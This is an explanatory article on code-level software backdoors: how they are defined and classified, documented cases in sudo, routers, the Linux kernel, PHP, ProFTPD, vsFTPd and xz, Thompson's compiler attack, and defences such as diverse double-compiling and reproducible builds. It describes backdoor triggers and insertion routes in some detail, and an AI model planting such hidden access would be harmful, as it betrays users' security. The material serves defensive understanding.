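# Software backdoors: how hidden functions in programs work, how their attack surface was reduced, and how the idea passed to machine learning

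## What a software backdoor is made of

A software backdoor is a function hidden in a program that gives access to anyone who knows its secret input. The rest of the program is legitimate and works normally. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a backdoor to a hidden, unguarded castle door that lets anyone who knows about it get past all the walls. Attackers have planted backdoors in popular open-source software, including the programming language PHP, the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the compression tool xz. Analysts have found others in the built-in software of network routers. People also use the word for secret circuits in processors, weaknesses planted in encryption algorithms, and behaviour planted in machine learning models. A backdoor in the code of an ordinary program is called a code-level backdoor.

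Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate it with sudo, a command on Unix systems that lets a permitted user run something as another user, usually one with more rights. Bob enters his own password. If the password is correct and Bob has permission, sudo runs his command as Alice; otherwise it prints an error message. A single function inside sudo makes that decision, and in the example an attacker has added one comparison to it. Simplified, the function now looks like this:

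```
result = genuine_check(password)
if password == "let_me_in":      # added by the attacker
    result = SUCCESS
return result
```

The original check still runs and real passwords still work, so nobody who uses sudo normally will notice a difference. But when the password is "let_me_in", the added lines change the result of the check to success. Anyone who knows that password can act as root, the administrator account with full privileges, on every machine that runs the altered sudo.

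Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, and privileges determine what the system then allows them to do. Sudo relies on this function to authenticate users before granting them privileges, so a two-line change there is as useful to an intruder as the administrator's password.

The lines above are source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine code that the computer runs. A reviewer who has the source of sudo and reads the right function may well spot the extra comparison. Makers of routers and cameras often ship only binaries, in a package called firmware, and keep the source code and the log of changes private. An analyst must then start with a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices*, warns that disassembly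 is imperfect and that any code it misses is left out of all later analysis.

From there the analyst can use static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines a program without running it, and tends to overestimate what the program does because it includes code that may never run. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records its behavior, and tends to underestimate what the program can do because it covers only the paths taken by the chosen inputs. In the altered sudo, static analysis shows the comparison with "let_me_in" among all the program's other comparisons, most of which are harmless. Dynamic analysis shows nothing unusual until someone enters exactly the right password.

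### Three definitions

An early definition comes from work on monitoring network traffic. Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Backdoors*, call a backdoor a mechanism "surreptitiously introduced into a computer system to facilitate unauthorized access". They had in mind an intruder who has already broken in and wants an easy way back, such as a remote-login server on an unusual port (a port is a numbered channel on which a program receives network traffic). Their definition requires secrecy and a lack of permission, but the lack of permission turned out to be hard to observe. At large sites, Zhang and Paxson found many users who routinely connected to servers on unusual ports for mundane administrative reasons. They called these "benign backdoors" and concluded that a site needs a policy on which access it allows, because traffic alone does not show whether access is authorized.

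Their definition also leaves open what the mechanism consists of, as Thomas and Francillon pointed out in *Backdoors* in 2018. By then, attention had moved from separate programs that an intruder installs to code inside programs that people install themselves. In *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, Wysopal and Eng distinguished in 2007 between system-level backdoors, backdoors in cryptographic algorithms and backdoors within an application, such as the altered sudo.

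Felix Schuster and Thorsten Holz narrowed the focus again in *Towards Reducing the Attack Surface of Software Backdoors* (2013). Their tool, *WEASEL*, is for identifying and eliminating backdoors in server applications, which are programs that wait for requests from other machines. In practice it works with two kinds of backdoor, which a table in the slides of a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference on open-source software, lists as authentication bypass and hidden command. An analyst who can find where a server decides whom to admit and where it sorts incoming commands knows where to look first for these backdoors. The sudo example above falls outside this scope because sudo is not a server, even though the added lines provide a way around authentication.

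Thomas and Francillon wanted a definition that would hold for any system, including hardware. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises the security a system's users expect, by giving access to functions or information that would otherwise require privileges. They add two requirements to earlier definitions. An analyst must be able to break the construct down into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state, which are the parts to look for in the code. They also try to make "hidden" and "intentional" checkable by requiring that the construct be present, at least in part, in both the system as its developer conceived it and the system as it really is, but absent from the system as the user imagines it.

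### The four parts

According to Thomas and Francillon, a backdoor needs all four parts to work. They tested the scheme on eleven backdoors that analysts had found by hand in real devices. Two of these show how much backdoors can differ and still fit the scheme.

The first backdoor is in routers made by D-Link, which owners configure through a web page that asks for a login. Every web browser sends a short text, the user-agent string, that identifies the browser. If that text matches a fixed string, the router skips the login. The second backdoor is in a router made by Tenda, whose built-in web server contains another, undocumented server. This hidden server listens for packets sent by UDP, a simple protocol for sending single messages over a network, and runs whatever command a correctly formed packet contains.

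The input source is the channel by which the secret input arrives, such as a keyboard, a network connection or, for a backdoor that opens only at certain hours, the system clock. For sudo, it is the input from which the program reads the password. For the D-Link router, it is the network connection that carries ordinary requests for the configuration page. The Tenda backdoor uses a separate channel, UDP port 7329, while the web server's normal traffic arrives on TCP ports 80 or 443, so somebody who tests only the web page will never reach the backdoor. Thomas and Francillon expect Weasel to miss it because Weasel relies on one input channel to reveal everything of interest.

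A trigger is the condition that the secret input must satisfy. Thomas and Francillon treat it as a function that returns yes or no, however many checks the code performs. The sudo trigger is a single check on the password, and the D-Link router's is a single check on the user-agent string. Thomas remarks that this string normally has nothing to do with authentication, so a reviewer who reads only the login code could miss the check. The Tenda trigger has two conditions, a fixed marker text in the packet and the letter x in a particular field. The trigger in a Sony camera, also among the eleven, requires a request to a particular address with two secret parameters, together with a fixed user name and password.

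The payload is whatever runs between the trigger and the access gained. In sudo it is a single assignment that overwrites failure with success. The D-Link payload is even smaller, because the match itself moves the request to the authenticated side without further computation. The Tenda payload is open-ended, because the web server passes text from the packet to a standard function that runs it as an operating system command, so the sender chooses what the router does. An analyst can list everything the sudo backdoor does by reading its code, but can't do this for the Tenda backdoor because part of the program arrives from outside.

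The last component is the privileged state, in which the intruder has access that the system should have refused. In sudo and the D-Link router, legitimate users reach the same state with a correct password, so an administrator who saw only the end of a backdoor session would have trouble telling it from a normal one. The Tenda backdoor leads to a state that depends on the command in the packet and that no one can reach through the router's web page. A video recorder made by Q-See has several fixed passwords, some of which open an alternative control panel with greater rights than the ordinary administrator has.

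The scheme's fit with all eleven devices is less impressive than it sounds, because documented backdoors, as Thomas and Francillon say themselves, are generally simple and mostly wait for some fixed piece of text. All eleven also use a network connection as input source. Thomas and Francillon add a twelfth, more intricate case from the research literature, and they concede that the scheme would have difficulty describing a backdoor that leaks secrets through a deliberate side channel, such as timing. Still, the four parts work well as a vocabulary for backdoors in programs, and they let us say precisely which part of a backdoor a given defence attacks.

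### Four views of one system

The second half of the definition compares what different people believe about the same system. To make the comparison exact, Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states S, a starting state i, a set of final states F, a set of conditions Σ, and a rule δ that determines which state follows when a given condition holds. They write this as θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ).

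They then draw up four such machines. The developer's view is the system as the person who wrote it, or who wrote the backdoor, understands it. The actual view is the system as it really behaves. The expected view is what the user believes, and different users may believe different things. The reverse-engineered view is what an analyst has worked out so far. It starts as a copy of the expected view and grows as the analyst finds states and transitions that the user did not know about. For the altered sudo, the expected and the actual view differ by one line:

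```
Expected by the user
  [prompt] -- correct password --> [command runs as Alice]
  [prompt] -- anything else -----> [error message]

Actual
  [prompt] -- correct password --> [command runs as Alice]
  [prompt] -- "let_me_in" -------> [command runs as Alice]
  [prompt] -- anything else -----> [error message]
```

The attacker's view matches the second diagram. The analyst's view initially matches the first and, if the analysis goes well, eventually matches the second.

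Formally, an analyst has detected a backdoor when the analyst's machine, θ_R, meets three conditions. It contains all the states of the trigger and the payload (S_trigger ∪ S_payload ⊆ S_R), with the same transitions between them. At least one state of θ_R leads into the trigger. Finally, some condition σ leads from the end of the trigger to the start of the payload (δ_R(f, σ) = i_payload). An analyst who has found only the string "let_me_in" in the binary has a clue but has not yet detected the backdoor, because the link from the string to the overwritten result is still missing.

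These conditions concern structure. Whether somebody meant the structure to be there is a separate matter, and here Thomas and Francillon look at the link between trigger and payload. In sudo that link is explicit: it is a branch in the program, and somebody had to write it. A programming error can produce a link that nobody wrote down. Take a login function that copies the user name and password into a space of 80 characters without checking their length. Input that is too long spills over into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps track of which instruction comes next. An attacker who chooses the surplus characters well can send the program anywhere. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. In the diagram below, the wavy arrow stands for a transition that exists nowhere in the code:

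```
  [login check] -- correct password --> [logged in]
  [login check] -- wrong password ----> [refused]
  [login check] ~~ overlong input ~~~~> [code of the attacker's choice]
```

An intentional backdoor, in their terms, is one with an explicit link. A deniable backdoor has a link that looks like a bug, although there are non-technical grounds to think that somebody planted it. An accidental vulnerability has the same kind of link and no sign of intent. The four views sort these cases, and ordinary administrator access, as follows:

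| Construct | Developer's view | Actual view | User's expected view | Analyst's view, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary administrator access | present | present | present | present |
| Intentional backdoor | present | present | absent | present |
| Deniable backdoor | cannot be settled | present | absent | present |
| Accidental vulnerability | absent | present | absent | present |

The last three rows differ only in the column for the developer's view. An analyst can measure the actual view and ask users about the expected one, but has to infer the developer's view.

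### A backdoor that looks like a bug

A buffer overflow planted on purpose makes a deniable backdoor that is easy to build, but anyone who discovers it can use it, and the planter cannot control how. The planter can limit access by putting an explicit check in front of the bug. Thomas and Francillon sketch a login that sends every user to a sound password routine except "bugdoor", who gets a routine with an overflow in it. This keeps out people who do not know the name, but it leaves a strange comparison in the program for an analyst to find.

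Dennis Andriesse and Herbert Bos built a subtler version in the web server Nginx in 2014, as a research demonstration. Thomas and Francillon use it as their example of deniability. The attacker sends a web request with a malformed header. One function reads the header and leaves values behind in temporary memory. A second function, which handles the error, uses two variables that were never given starting values and happen to occupy the same memory. They therefore contain whatever the first function left there, which depends on the attacker's request. With the right request, the second function treats these values as an error handler to call and jumps to an address that the attacker has determined.

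Variables without a starting value are a common mistake, and a reviewer would most likely fix these two and move on. The payload that the jump leads to is harder to pass off as a mistake. Andriesse and Bos hid it in the machine code. On x86 processors, the type found in most PCs and servers, the same bytes form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. The fragments look like part of the program when read normally, but carry out the backdoor's work when the processor starts at a shifted position.

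Thomas and Francillon class the whole backdoor as deniable because its trigger looks like a bug, but they add that the payload, once found, is arguably intentional. The author of such a backdoor gives up some deniability to gain control. A bug alone proves nothing about its author, but anyone who finds it can use it. Adding prepared code lets the author decide what the bug does, but that code is evidence of intent.

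### Intent and its evidence

Thomas and Francillon find that, by their definitions, none of the eleven real devices has a deniable backdoor. Every link is explicit, and they conclude that the manufacturers should be held accountable for the backdoors. The D-Link case strongly supports this conclusion, because the last 23 characters of the secret user-agent string spell "editby04882joelbackdoor" when read backwards.

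Others among the eleven are less clear. A Western Digital network storage device logs a visitor in as administrator if a cookie (a small value that the browser stores and sends back) identifies the visitor as one. The check is explicit, so the device counts as having an intentional backdoor, but a careless programmer could have written the same check assuming that only real administrators would have the cookie. The marker text that opens the Tenda router ends in "mfg", which looks like short for "manufacturing", so the backdoor may have been a factory tool. An explicit link is good evidence that somebody wrote the code on purpose, but weaker evidence that they meant to let strangers in.

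Makers usually deny that they inserted a backdoor deliberately. According to Thomas, many of them dismiss reported backdoors as accidents or debugging leftovers. Researchers also disagree about whether a backdoor has to be intentional. Kokkonis and colleagues call a forgotten debug access an unintentional backdoor, though it would be intentional on Thomas and Francillon's definition. In *Firmalice*, Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2015) use "backdoor" informally for any authentication bypass, including one that results from an error, and treat deliberate insertion as a further case. It also matters whose intention counts. Thomas describes a backdoor in routers from Cisco, Netgear and Linksys that came from code all three had taken from one supplier, SerComm. Whoever wrote the backdoor knew about it, but the companies selling the routers may not have.

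When a backdoor looks like a bug, evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. A log of changes, if one exists, can show who added the suspicious lines and when. If only binaries exist, an analyst can compare successive versions, find the one in which the construct first appears, and ask whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. Code that only raises someone's privileges, and that no normal path through the program reaches, also suggests intent. Thomas and Francillon treat all of these as indications rather than proof, because each relies on human judgement. They write that no one can tell a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability by the code alone. Veracode's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007), a set of slides from the security company where Wysopal and Eng worked, likewise states that no program can determine the intent behind another program's logic.

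That seriously limits detection, at least if detecting a backdoor means accusing someone of planting it. It matters much less to somebody who only wants a safe router, because an unneeded function that lets strangers run commands is worth removing whether a spy or a hurried technician wrote it.

### Attack surface

The attack surface of a system consists of the parts through which an attacker can enter or affect it. On a router, these include the open ports, the pages and commands its servers accept, and the code that handles each. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, reduced the attack surface of the kernel, the core of an operating system, by automatically leaving out whatever a given workload and its hardware did not need. By their measure, it shrank by about half or more for realistic server uses. This method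 works without anyone knowing beforehand which of the omitted parts are dangerous.

Reducing the attack surface for backdoors means limiting the places where one can hide, the channels that lead to it, and the harm it can do once open. The four parts of a backdoor show where to make these reductions. The Tenda backdoor needs UDP port 7329, but the router's web page does not, so a firewall can block the port and remove the input source without the owner losing anything. If the web server does not need to start arbitrary commands, removing its ability to do so disables the payload, even if the trigger remains and nobody knows about it. Less code in the web server would also have made the second server harder to hide.

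This treatment is harder to apply to the other two examples. The D-Link backdoor uses the same channel as the configuration page, so an owner who closes the channel also loses the page, though accepting requests only from inside the home network helps. Sudo exists to let people act as other users, and the backdoor abuses that power. A machine on which nobody needs to switch users can do without sudo, but on any other machine somebody has to find the backdoor's comparison in the code.

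## How backdoors get into programs unseen

Anyone who searches the source code of sudo for a stray comparison is assuming that this source is what became the program on the machine. Several steps lie between the two. Developers keep source code in a repository, a store that records each change, or commit, with a name, a date and a short message. Now and then they pack the source into an archive and publish it as a release. A distribution such as Debian or Fedora, which combines thousands of programs into a complete operating system, downloads the archive, compiles it together with libraries from other projects, and sends the binary to its users. An attacker can add a backdoor at any of these steps:

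```
repository ---> release archive ---> compilation ---> binary ---> user
    ^                  ^               ^       ^
  commit           replaced         library  compiler
                   archive
```

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) groups the known attacks on open-source projects into malicious commits, infected release packages and compromised dependencies. The paper's tool, Lily, checks new commits and releases for signs of all three. Attackers can also insert backdoors through the compiler.

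According to Veracode, the person who adds a backdoor often has legitimate access to the code. Borland's database Interbase accepted the user name "politically" with the password "correct" for seven years. The backdoor became known in 2001, shortly after the source code became public.

### A change in the source

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel kept their master copy in BitKeeper, a commercial version control system. Some of them disliked it, so BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, maintained a duplicate in the older system CVS. On 4 November somebody changed the duplicate directly, using the name of the kernel developer David Miller. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, posted the two added lines to the kernel's mailing list. They sit in the code behind wait4, a function with which a program waits for another to finish:

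```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The first half of the condition checks whether the caller has set an unusual combination of two options. The second half sets the caller's user ID to 0, which makes the caller root. It looks like a check on whether the caller is already root, because C's assignment operator, "=", is only one character shorter than "==", which compares two values. C evaluates the second half only if the first is true, so ordinary calls to wait4 do not have this effect. The assignment itself has the value 0, which counts as false, so the error line never runs and the calling program continues with full privileges.

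According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), a casual reader, even an expert, would take this for harmless error checking. Larry McVoy, the head of BitMover, overlooked the single equals sign. A script had caught the change by exporting BitKeeper's files to CVS every night and comparing checksums, short values computed from a file's contents, on both sides. McVoy first announced the mismatch as an annoyance for CVS users and asked whoever was responsible to step forward. People on the mailing list worked out what the changed lines did only after another subscriber asked to see them. BitMover had corrected the file within 24 hours.

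Opinions differed on how close the attack had come to succeeding. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, replied that the lines could not have reached an official release. He said changes came to him either by email, where he would have read any that touched core files, or through BitKeeper, from people who did not use the CVS copy. McVoy thought that a CVS user might have unknowingly mailed in a patch containing the two lines. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, added that a distribution might have built its kernel from the CVS copy. Torvalds's argument depends partly on his reading patches carefully, which McVoy had just failed to do with these lines.

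By the definitions in the previous section, the code alone makes this a good candidate for a deniable backdoor, because typing "=" for "==" is among the most common mistakes in C. C requires the parentheses around the assignment, so they are weak evidence of intent, though one subscriber read them that way because they also suppress a compiler warning. The break-in is better evidence of intent. The change was made under a false name, lacked the usual pointer to its approval, and did not appear in BitKeeper. Nobody has identified the attacker.

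The attack on PHP in March 2021 was much cruder. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and its developers kept the source in Git, a version control system. Git lets anyone write any name into a commit's author field, and the server checks only the account that uploads the commit. Nikita Popov (2021), a prominent PHP maintainer, announced that two malicious commits had arrived on 28 March, one under the name of the project's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and the other under Popov's own.

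Both commits had the message "typo fix", according to PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021). They made PHP look for a request header named "User-Agentt", which differs from the genuine "User-Agent" by a second t. If the header's text began with "zerodium", PHP ran the rest as program code. The company Zerodium buys knowledge of unpatched vulnerabilities. The inserted lines, which appear in PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), included a remark that somebody had sold the code to Zerodium in 2017. WeLiveSecurity (2021) interprets this as an attempt to implicate the company.

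Contributors found the first commit by reading it. The project reviews commits after they arrive, and one contributor asked what the new line was for. Going by the timestamps, Popov removed the change a little over five hours after the upload. The attacker then undid the removal with a commit in Popov's name, which a second maintainer, Levi Morrison, reversed in under two hours. The changes were on a development branch not due for release until the end of the year, so no published version contained them.

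The PHP project took longer to establish how the attacker got in. Popov first suspected a stolen account. When he found no trace of either commit in the usual upload log, he suspected a compromised server instead. PHP withdrew that explanation in an update on 6 April. The server also accepted uploads over the web with a user name and password, which Popov had not known, and these uploads bypassed the usual log. The web server's log showed that the attacker made a few wrong guesses at each user name and got in as soon as the name was right. That pattern suggests that the attacker already had the passwords, possibly from a leaked user database, although Popov could not explain why someone with that database would need to guess names. The project moved to GitHub, a commercial host for Git repositories, and required a second proof of identity from everyone who could change the code.

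### A replaced archive

Attackers who cannot change a program's repository may still be able to change what people download. On 28 November 2010, attackers broke into the main distribution server of ProFTPD, a program for transferring files between machines, and replaced the source files of version 1.3.3c. They probably got in through an unpatched flaw in the FTP server software, according to the project's own account in CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010). LinuxSecurity's *Back door in ProFTPD FTP server* identifies that software as ProFTPD itself, which the developers were using to distribute their code.

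Anyone who sent the altered program the command HELP followed by a secret word got a root shell, a prompt for typing commands as administrator. The program also contacted a fixed network address on installation, so the attackers learned where their victims were. All the official mirrors copied their files from the server, so they spread the altered files too. Daniel Austin noticed the modification, and the project heard of it on 1 December. Its warning covered everyone who had downloaded that version up to 2 December.

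In the summer of 2011, somebody replaced the archive of vsFTPd 2.3.4 on the master site with an altered version that opened a root shell if the user name contained ":)". Chris Evans, the program's author, found no attempt to disguise the code. Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* quotes his surprise that the backdoor, unlike the one in ProFTPD, did not report new installations to anyone, which left the attacker with no obvious way to find victims. Evans expected any major distributor to notice the tampering.

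The backdoored vsftpd archive was online from 30 June to 3 July, according to the official vulnerability entry reproduced in Averlon's *CVE-2011-2523*. A timestamp on the archive had at first suggested that it had been up since February. Solar Designer, who had reported the case to an open-source security mailing list in *vsftpd download backdoored* (2011), checked a copy downloaded in March and found it clean. He guessed that the backdoored archive had been up for one to three days.

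A simple signature check would have exposed the altered vsFTPd archive at once. Evans signed his releases by using a private key to compute a value from the archive, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. An intruder on the download server can replace the archive and any checksum printed beside it, but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. When Evans ran the check on the altered archive, it reported a bad signature, according to the output Shnurapet quotes in *vsftpd in the news*. ProFTPD's developers published signatures too. Signatures protect only people who check them, which is why Solar Designer used the case to press distributions to demand signatures and verify them.

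Veracode describes two earlier cases of this kind of tampering. In 2002 someone altered the source release of tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic. Compiling it also built and started a separate program that took commands from outside through port 1963, and the altered tcpdump hid the traffic on that port from its user. In 2007 intruders on a distribution server altered the blogging software WordPress so that they could run commands through hidden request parameters. Somebody spotted that change within a week.

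### A compromised dependency

A signature proves only that the holder of the key made the archive. In the XZ case, the attacker held a key that users had been told to trust.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that thousands of other programs use. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. From 2021 an account named Jia Tan sent him useful patches, while other accounts with no known history complained about slow progress and urged him to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and published two versions with a backdoor, 5.6.0 in February 2024 and 5.6.1 in March.

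The attacker split the backdoor between two places. The machine code was compressed inside files disguised as test data, damaged archives like those a compression project keeps to check its error handling. These files were in the public repository, but nobody can read such data by eye. The instructions for unpacking them were in a build script included in the release archive but not in the repository. When a distribution compiled the release archive for a common type of Linux system, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma.

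The target was OpenSSH, whose server program, sshd, lets administrators log in to machines over the network. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but several distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts other services. This modification used a systemd library that depended on liblzma. Even a complete review of OpenSSH's source code would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

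Openwall's *liblzma.so infection* follows the code from there. The backdoor starts while the system is still loading libraries and choosing the fastest version of a checksum function for the processor. It then checks that the program is /usr/sbin/sshd, that it is not running in debugging mode, and that certain environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) are absent. Some of these variables belong to tools for inspecting how programs load libraries. Another, TERM, is normally present when someone starts a program by hand in a terminal, so an analyst who ran sshd that way would have seen an ordinary server.

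If all the checks succeed, the backdoor redirects a function that sshd uses to verify login keys. The redirected function searches the key for a hidden message and runs the command inside if the attacker has signed it. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the input source is the login connection and the trigger is a cryptographic signature. Anyone who discovered the vsFTPd trigger, ":)", could use it on any infected server, but even a complete analysis of the XZ backdoor does not reveal the private key needed to use it.

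Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that logins through sshd were taking about half a second longer than they should, a delay caused by the backdoor's inefficient code. He also remembered odd memory errors in a test involving liblzma, and traced both problems to the library. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoor was released. By then the altered versions had reached the development branches of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases.

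### The compiler

All these attacks left evidence outside the finished program that a patient reader could have found, such as two lines in a kernel file or a build script that was not in the repository. An attacker who controls the compiler can avoid leaving such evidence.

In their 1974 report for the US Air Force, *Multics Security Evaluation*, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described how a backdoor can get into a program unseen. Multics was an operating system that many people could use at once, and the Air Force wanted to know whether it could keep users with different security clearances apart. Karger and Schell broke into running Multics systems and planted what they called trap doors. Schell recalled in a 1979 article, *Computer Security*, that one trap door took fewer than ten instructions among some 100,000 and opened only with a password. They had put it into the manufacturer's master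 copy, so the manufacturer delivered it to customers. The manufacturer's staff could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

The 1974 report compares the places where a trap door can be placed. A trap door in source code survives every recompilation, but anyone who reads the source can see it. Putting it in the binary instead hides it from those readers, but the next recompilation removes it. A trap door in the compiler avoids both drawbacks. An altered compiler for PL/I, the language used for most of the core of Multics, could detect that it was compiling part of the core and add a trap door to the resulting binary. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so it could pass on the alteration whenever someone recompiled it. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler trap doors, a cost they considered trivial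 for a foreign intelligence service.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, turned this idea into a working program. He explained it in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. He credited the idea to an Air Force document on Multics whose title he could not recall.

It begins with a program that prints its own source code. Thompson wrote his in C; in Python, two lines are enough:

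```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program uses the text stored in s both as a template and as the data it inserts into that template. Its output is its own two lines of code. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of additional code and reproduce that too.

Next he showed how a compiler can retain knowledge that has disappeared from its source. C programmers write "\n" for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is itself a C program, and the part of it that handles this code says, in effect, that "\n" means "\n". The number behind it, 10, appears nowhere in the source. It is in the binary of the existing compiler, which puts it into the next one. Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v", for a vertical tab. The old compiler would reject a definition that uses "\v", so the programmer has to state the number once:

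```
if (c == 'v') return 11;       /* compile this version first   */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';     /* then replace it with this    */
```

After the first compilation, the new binary contains the rule that "\v" means 11. The programmer can now change the source to the second line, and every later compiler will get the number from the compiler that built it, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

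In the last stage, Thompson applied this to a backdoor. He added two rules to the compiler:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a second, secret password
    if source is the C compiler:
        add both of these rules
    translate source as usual
```

The rule for the login program inserts the backdoor, but on its own it would be easy to find in the compiler's source. The rule for the compiler uses the self-reproducing program from the first stage to insert both rules into any new compiler. Thompson compiled this altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the original source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source with the installed binary produced another compiler with both rules, and compiling the clean login source produced a login program that accepted a secret password. Reading the source of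 either program doesn't reveal the backdoor, and recompiling them with the installed binary doesn't remove it.

Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they have not written entirely themselves. He noted that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. The attack's weak point is that its hidden rules must recognise the login program and the compiler, which change over the years. If a rule stops matching the compiler's source, the next version of the compiler will be built without the hidden rules. If a rule matches too loosely, it may damage an unrelated program and draw attention.

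Attackers have since targeted programmers' tools, though the best-known cases are simpler than Thompson's. A virus named Induc, found in 2009, altered a library file of the Delphi programming system, so every program compiled on an infected machine carried the virus to the next machine. In 2015, developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming environment, from unofficial sites and unknowingly published infected apps. In both cases, a developer could end the infection on a machine by installing a fresh copy of the tools from their maker. This would not work against Thompson's attack, because the maker's own copy is infected.

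An attacker may be able to exploit an existing compiler bug instead of altering the compiler. In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr describes work with Scotty Bauer and Pascal Cuoq on a version of sudo whose source contains no backdoor. A bug in version 3.3 of clang, a widely used C compiler, makes it translate part of that source wrongly, which creates the backdoor. The attacker only has to get an innocent-looking patch accepted and wait for a distribution to compile the program with that version of clang. Regehr suspects that most backdoors of this type, if any exist, will never be discovered.

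### Diverse double-compiling

For twenty years, there was no practical defense against Thompson's attack short of writing a new compiler by hand. In 2005, David A. Wheeler described a method in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that uses an independent compiler to check whether a suspect compiler matches its source code. He proved the method's properties in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

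Call the binary of the suspect compiler A and its source code s. Call the independent compiler T, for trusted. T can come from another company, run on another machine or be twenty years old, and may produce slow code, as long as it can compile s. Write c(s) for the binary that a compiler c produces from s. The check consists of two compilations and a comparison:

```
stage 1  =  T(s)
stage 2  =  (stage 1)(s)
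compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit
```

Comparing stage 1 directly with A would show thousands of harmless differences, because two compilers choose different instructions for the same source. But if T compiled s correctly, stage 1 behaves as s specifies, so its output depends on s, not on T. A clean A also behaves as s specifies, and if its makers built it by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, then A(s) = A. Since stage 1 and a clean A behave identically, they must produce the same output when they compile s, so stage 2 should match A bit for bit.

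Suppose that A contains Thompson's two rules and s is clean. T does not contain the rules, so stage 1 lacks them. Stage 1 compiles s faithfully, so stage 2 lacks them as well. A still has them, so stage 2 does not match A. An attacker could prevent this mismatch only by also corrupting T with rules that recognise s and insert exactly the same code.

Wheeler proved that a match between the files means A corresponds to its source, provided that a few assumptions hold. T must compile s correctly, though it may have bugs or even malicious rules that don't affect s. The computer, operating system and file comparison tool used for the check must not interfere with the compilations. The investigator must also have the right source code, including that of any older version used to build A, because the method compiles that version in stage 1.

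A mismatch proves less than a match, because the argument that a clean compiler will match also assumes that compilation is deterministic and that the source code s does not depend on details the C language leaves open. When Wheeler tried the method in 2005 on tcc, a small C compiler, with the GNU compiler GCC as the trusted compiler T, the binaries at first differed. He traced one difference to two unused bytes in the storage of certain long numbers, which tcc had filled with whatever happened to be in memory. It took careful investigation to establish that this was a flaw in tcc rather than an attack.

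For his dissertation, Wheeler also tested two Lisp compilers, one of which another researcher had deliberately corrupted in Thompson's manner. The corrupted compiler failed the comparison, as it should. He then tested GCC, using an Intel compiler as the trusted compiler T. GCC matched, which was the more demanding result because it showed that the method works on a large compiler in everyday use. Wheeler tested no corrupted compiler from the wild because none was known.

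Diverse double-compiling cannot detect a backdoor that is visible in the source. If s itself contains Thompson's two rules, T compiles them into stage 1 along with everything else, stage 1 compiles them into stage 2, and stage 2 equals A. The match is correct, since the binary does correspond to its source. The method would also pass the version of clang that Regehr and colleagues exploited, because the bug is in clang's source and the binary reproduces it. Wheeler's method makes the compiler's source worth reading by ruling out anything else hidden in the binary, but someone still has to read that source to find a backdoor in it.

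### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same binary, and for a long time most software didn't meet this condition. Compilers and packaging tools recorded the time and the name of the directory, or listed files in whatever order the disk returned them. Two honest people who compiled the same release got different files, and neither could tell whether the other's contained something extra. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions obtains an identical binary. Developers make builds reproducible by removing the causes of variation one by one, for example by making every tool use the date of the last source change instead of the current time.

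Independent parties can then rebuild a distribution's packages and compare the results with what it ships. This exposes a backdoor inserted during compilation on one machine. Intruders at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, inserted one this way in 2020. Their program watched the company's build server, replaced one source file with an altered version whenever a compilation began, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to its customers. Building the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different file.

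Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. The distributions compiled the release archive that Jia Tan had published, and that archive contained the script that added the hidden code. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the same archive would have got an identical package, including the backdoor, and a report that it was reproducible.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the additional script. In 2024 that difference was easy to overlook, because projects that use the same old build tools as XZ routinely generate scripts when they make a release, so their archives always contain files that are not in the repository. If a project makes its archives reproducible too, by generating them automatically from a known commit, an extra file becomes a warning. This would have made the script harder to hide, but the test files with the machine code were already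 in the repository, and a trusted maintainer could have committed the script there as well and hoped that nobody read it.

Reproducible builds also help after an attack. Machines that compile packages for a distribution may have run the altered XZ library, so other packages built on them could also be compromised. If those packages are reproducible, developers can check them by rebuilding them on a clean machine and comparing the results.

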